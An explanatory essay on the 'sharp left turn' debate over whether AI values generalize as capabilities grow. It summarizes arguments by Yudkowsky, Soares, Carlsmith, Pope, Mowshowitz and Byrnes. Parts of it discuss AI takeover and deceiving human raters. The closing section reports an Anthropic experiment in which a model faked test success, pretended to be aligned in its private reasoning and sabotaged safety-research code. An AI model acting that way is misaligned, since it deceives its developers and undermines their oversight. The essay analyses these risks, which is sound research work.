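Beren Millidge (2024) reversed the pessimists' slogan in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. Byrnes, who also attributes the argument to Pope, summarizes it as the claim that people usually find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. So if developers can give an AI people's preferences at all, those preferences will already cover things that nobody can yet do. The baseline here is what people prefer, which is closest to endorsement, though it relies on their present opinions rather than careful reflection.

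### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the pessimistic case to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They again use evolution to show that training produces unexpected desires. For example, humans evolved a taste for sugar, which supplied energy, and then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument in this way:

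1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one with almost no value for humans.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it most wanted.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, the result will be a world with almost no value for humans.

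Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic but speaks for himself, doubts that an AI's drives will be entirely strange. Ancestral humans had no concept of fitness to adopt as a goal, whereas an AI learns human concepts from an enormous amount of human writing. He also thinks that people who took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot as bad news should take the better behaviour of later chatbots as good news. But he finds the premise plausible, partly because some AI systems have produced very odd private reasoning while considering whether to cheat.

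In his main objection, Carlsmith largely accepts that an AI's values will generalize imperfectly but disputes how good they need to be. The argument requires those values to be exactly right because it assumes that the AI will rule the world and optimize for them without limit. Carlsmith wouldn't trust a human in that role either. He proposes that developers build systems that follow instructions safely, and he points out that an AI can behave strangely in some situations without seizing power in the situations where it could. For example, image classifiers can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but that alone doesn't make them dangerous. He grants that an AI with ambitious long-term goals would have reasons to seize power, and that developers have to solve this problem.

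The philosopher William MacAskill focused on the comparison with evolution in a short review from September 2025. He argued that developers can observe an AI in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape individual minds more finely than natural selection could, look inside them to some extent, and train them not to seek power. Clara Collier objected in her Asterisk review that the book assumes a sudden jump in ability with little defence. Her objection concerns the distribution shift, because developers who meet new conditions gradually can correct mistakes before building the next system.

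In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the broader pessimistic case. He rejected the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, arguing that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He still considered dangerous behaviour a real risk, since some of those motives could be bad. Amodei has an interest in the answer because his company sells such models, but outside researchers can test his claim.

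The table compares the arguments. Where a writer gives no explicit threshold, the last column shows the one that the argument needs.

| Argument | Baseline for people | Standard for AI | Distribution shift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Fitness | What developers trained it for | A burst of new technology, or a sharp gain in AI ability | People explicitly pursue fitness; an AI doesn't kill everyone |
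| Soares, 2022 | Fitness | What developers intend | An AI masters fields far beyond its training | People want to eat only for fitness; an AI is unlikely to kill a billion people |
| Pope, 2022 | Within-lifetime reward (continuity) | What training rewarded | A large gain in power during one life | Earlier values remain recognizable |
| Pope, 2023 | None, because he rejects the evolutionary evidence | Whether alignment techniques still work | AI does AI research or improves its own training data | No catastrophic conflict |
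| Millidge, 2024 | What people prefer now | What people prefer now | Tasks that nobody can yet do | People are happy with the AI's decisions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Fitness | What humans value | An AI gains the power to remake the world | Values close to exactly right |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | None | Safe instruction-following | An AI meets situations where it could seize power | It doesn't seize power |

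### The exchange between Pope and Mowshowitz

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who writes about AI, answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, and Pope replied at length in the comments. They disagreed about almost everything, but only part of the exchange is about whether values generalize well.

Pope and Mowshowitz began with why humans advanced so quickly, which Pope attributes to culture. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a human generation learns survives it, he calculates, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so he sees no similar untapped source of sudden progress for an AI. Mowshowitz replied that AIs doing research at machine speed, with many copies in parallel, could also speed up progress by orders of magnitude.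 Even if that took years, it seemed to him "a sharp enough left turn". Pope answered that fast progress is a sharp left turn only if alignment fails at the same time. This disagreement is about how to define a sharp left turn and doesn't involve a baseline.

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years to develop and that people consciously pursued fitness. He argued that this would surely make us less worried about AI, so observing the opposite should make us more worried. Pope replied that he found such a world nearly impossible. Soares's argument depends on general factors that produce left turns in many kinds of learning system, but Pope thinks the peculiarities of evolution made the human left turn almost certain with or without such factors.

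Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. If general factors would have guaranteed the human left turn, then:

odds of general factors afterwards = odds beforehand ÷ chance of the human left turn without them

Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that general factors exist, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| Chance of the human left turn without general factors | Confidence in general factors afterwards |
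|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 100% | 20% |

Mowshowitz is right that evolution provides some evidence unless the chance is exactly 100%. But if Pope's explanation is nearly complete, the evidence is too weak to matter. They couldn't settle the question because they didn't agree on how surprising human history was.

Mowshowitz also rejected the three conditions for repeating the human case. He saw no reason why a developer would have to create the inner learner deliberately, or why that learner would need to be billions of times more powerful rather than just powerful enough. He also argued that fitness did supervise culture, since celibate religious communities, for instance, limited their own growth, but that this check still failed once culture began to change quickly. Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a left turn with the same causes as the human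 one, not for every kind of misalignment. Mowshowitz accepted that an AI could become misaligned in other ways but did not see why the comparison needed such a close match.

The critics changed the baseline when they discussed the gap between human values and fitness. Pope argues that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs. This treats the individual brain, rather than the genome, as the learner, so the baseline becomes within-lifetime reward instead of fitness. His argument is compatible with people departing from fitness.

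Mowshowitz noticed this and objected that Pope had excluded the evolutionary part of the process from "the system". He then changed the standard himself, writing that if the outcome depends on the details of each learner's training, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques should not feel reassured. This is a point about developer intent, and it doesn't contradict Pope's claim about training runs. Pope found the objection baffling because he couldn't see where a system's alignment would come from if not from its training. By then they agreed that training determines values, but it was still open whether developers know which training produces the values they want.

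In the last part of the exchange, Mowshowitz argued that techniques that work on current AI systems could fail on much more capable ones, and that Pope's list compared systems of similar ability. Pope said his list concerned only the effects of AI systems doing AI research. Mowshowitz conceded that he had read it too broadly, but he still expected large enough advances to break every known technique. Another participant replied that more capable systems had so far been easier to work with in nearly every way. A critic pointed out that this pattern would end if a system began to scheme against its developers.

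### Claims that both sides can accept

Much of the sharp-left-turn argument is compatible with what its critics say. An AI can depart from what its developers wanted and still keep its values, just as the couple with the dog can score badly by fitness and well by reward.

Suppose a company rewards an assistant for high customer ratings, and the assistant comes to want customers to be pleased. The company later puts it in charge of refunds. It still wants customers to be pleased, so it refunds everyone who complains and loses the company a lot of money. The assistant has kept its value while gaining power, as Pope would predict, and has departed from what the company wanted, as Soares would predict.

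Capabilities could generalize further than alignment in one sense, and alignment further than capabilities in another. Most people can tell whether a bridge has collapsed, though few could design one. Millidge's point is that an AI could likewise learn what people prefer long before it can provide it. The pessimists fear that an AI could know what people prefer and still pursue something else. According to Byrnes, the optimists argue that a robust motive to be obedient or helpful would guide an AI in a wide variety of situations, while the pessimists ask whether the AI has a motive that robust.

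Yudkowsky also accepts part of Turner's argument about reward. He says humans came to care at least partly about things in the world, not only about their own internal signals. But he thinks this happened by accident and that developers have no reliable way to make it happen with a goal they choose.

### Where developers stand

One remaining disagreement is whether AI developers play the role of evolution or of the brain's reward circuits. Evolution acts on the genome, which corresponds to the code that sets up an AI's training. Reward circuits act on the connections in a brain, which correspond to a neural network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers do both, because they write the code and choose the signal that adjusts the weights at every step.

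Pope thinks the second job gives developers a great advantage. A person comes to want ice cream, for example, because she eats it and her reward circuits respond. Evolution couldn't select against this because there was no ice cream in the ancestral world. A developer who sees an AI enjoying its equivalent of ice cream can stop rewarding the AI for it. Pope advises developers not to reward AIs for bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy, because they often use learned reward functions that nobody fully understands.

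Yudkowsky replies with an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings also learns the errors. An AI can earn a high rating by deceiving the rater as well as by doing good work. Developers could therefore still train an AI to want the wrong thing even if they played exactly the same role in its training that reward circuits play in human learning.

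Pope is right that developers have far more control over what a system learns than evolution had, so many of the specific reasons why people don't pursue genetic fitness don't apply to AI. But more control helps only if developers can recognize a bad action. They can easily recognize a rude answer, but it is hard for them to find a hidden flaw in a long computer program.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model of AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs and builds humans 100,000 years ago.

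Ev gives humans brains that learn during life, then writes a reward function. She adds pain so that they avoid injury, and a reward for sweet food that gets stronger when they are hungry. She tests groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until each person is close to a local maximum of fitness, and leaves. She returns in 2025, after 5,000 generations, which Byrnes assumes for the sake of the story are too few for any important genetic change.

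In Byrnes's thought experiment, the designer of humans finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of a tattoo. She gave them a love of novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and they use it to explore video games at home. Some have changed the drives she carefully designed. Other species had surprised her before, usually because the climate changed or a competitor arrived. But humans created most of their new conditions themselves, by thinking of new ideas, keeping the ones that worked and building on them. Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more.

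| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | Programmers who design a future AI |
| Learning during a human life | Training |
| Adult humans | Trained AIs that continue to learn |
| 100,000 years without Ev | AIs that work things out without detailed human oversight |

The story clarifies evolution's role. In the usual comparison, natural selection is both the designer and the training process, so critics can object that it updates too slowly or that it never trains any one brain. In the story, Ev only writes the reward function and each brain learns from it, so the learner is clearly the brain. Ev is also more like a programmer than natural selection is, since a programmer may understand every line of the reward code and still not foresee what goals a system will develop.

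In 2023, Pope rejected an earlier version of this move, in which people he spoke to treated the programmers as the counterpart of evolution. He argued that programmers choose their methods for reasons that don't explain evolution's. This objection is weaker against Ev, who chooses deliberately and tests her designs. Byrnes discusses several of the remaining differences. Ev didn't watch over people while they learned, couldn't see inside their heads and never tried to make fitness an explicit goal. A reader added that developers give language models a far more detailed specification than a few drives for food and comfort, including court decisions, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt. Byrnes replied that no one can yet tell whether this will be enough, because he thinks the important test will come only when AIs learn open-endedly on their own.

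Readers also can't tell from the story whether Ev failed, because her design fits several goals. If people uploaded their minds to computers and settled the galaxy, she might be delighted or horrified. Byrnes calls questions about her real goal "very stupid", because she is fictional and readers can decide for themselves. He only needs her to be surprised. But a designer can be pleasantly surprised, so surprise doesn't establish misalignment. Unlike Ev, programmers can write down beforehand which outcomes they would hate.

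### Whether lasting values would be wanted

The other disagreement is about whether the values an AI keeps as its abilities grow are the ones its developers wanted. Optimists often treat persistence as good news. That is usually true for a dog lover, because we judge her values by what she came to love, but developers have to judge an AI's values by what they wanted. If the AI learned the wrong value in training, persistence makes matters worse, because the mistake doesn't go away on its own.

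It is also unclear what would persist. Byrnes gives the example of someone who used to climb hills for the views and now satisfies the same drive by enjoying the views in a Zelda game. An obedient AI might find an equally unexpected way to satisfy whatever drive had made it obedient. According to Byrnes, Soares has argued that open-ended learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reinterpret its goals. Byrnes is unsure, and considers this step neither safe by default nor hopeless.

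He raises a different problem for Millidge's standard. Governments permit and even fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks the risks of this research far outweigh its benefits. An AI that faithfully served its users' preferences might help with it. To try to talk people out of it, an AI would need a source of good judgement other than their current preferences. So a system that scores well against people's present preferences could still score badly against what they would endorse after more thought.

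Developers could also give AIs humanlike social drives and define "good" as whatever those AIs want after learning and reflection. Byrnes calls this a cop-out but takes it seriously because people already entrust the future to their children in much the same way. The AIs could hardly fail by that definition, so a good score would not be evidence that the developers would like the result.

### An experiment that separates intent, signal and behaviour

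In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested what a language model learns when its training signal differs from what its developers want.

They took a pretrained model and taught it some ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either extra training documents or its instructions. One trick makes a program exit early with a signal that falsely reports success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The developers wanted working programs, but the training rewarded any program that passed the automatic tests.

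The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had trained it to, in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

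MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied standard safety training, which rewarded the model for good answers in ordinary conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it had to act on its own. In another version of the experiment, they added a line to the instructions for the programming tasks saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

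| Situation | Score by training signal | Score by developer intent |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks in training | High, because the tests pass | Low, because many programs don't do the job |
| Conversations after safety training | High | High |
| Independent tasks after safety training | None, because training didn't cover them | Still low in some tasks |
| Other tasks, after training that allowed cheating | None, because training didn't cover them | Much better than without the added line |

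The cheating is misspecification, because the training signal rewarded something the developers didn't want, but the sabotage had never been rewarded, so it is a question of generalization. The sabotage supports the pessimists' claim that values carried over from training may be ones the developers never wanted, and that good behaviour in ordinary conversation can hide them.

Other results favour Pope. Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, which fits his advice not to reward bad actions. More varied safety training worked too. The added line, however, shows that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Both versions rewarded the same cheating, but the model generalized very differently with permission than without it. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action, if the model without permission learned to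 see itself as a cheat and the model with permission learned to follow instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating more likely by teaching the model the tricks and choosing tasks vulnerable to them, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. The tests used a different kind of task from the training, but the model gained no great new abilities in between. The experiment is therefore evidence about which values a training signal produces, not about Soares's prediction that alignment fails when abilities increase sharply.
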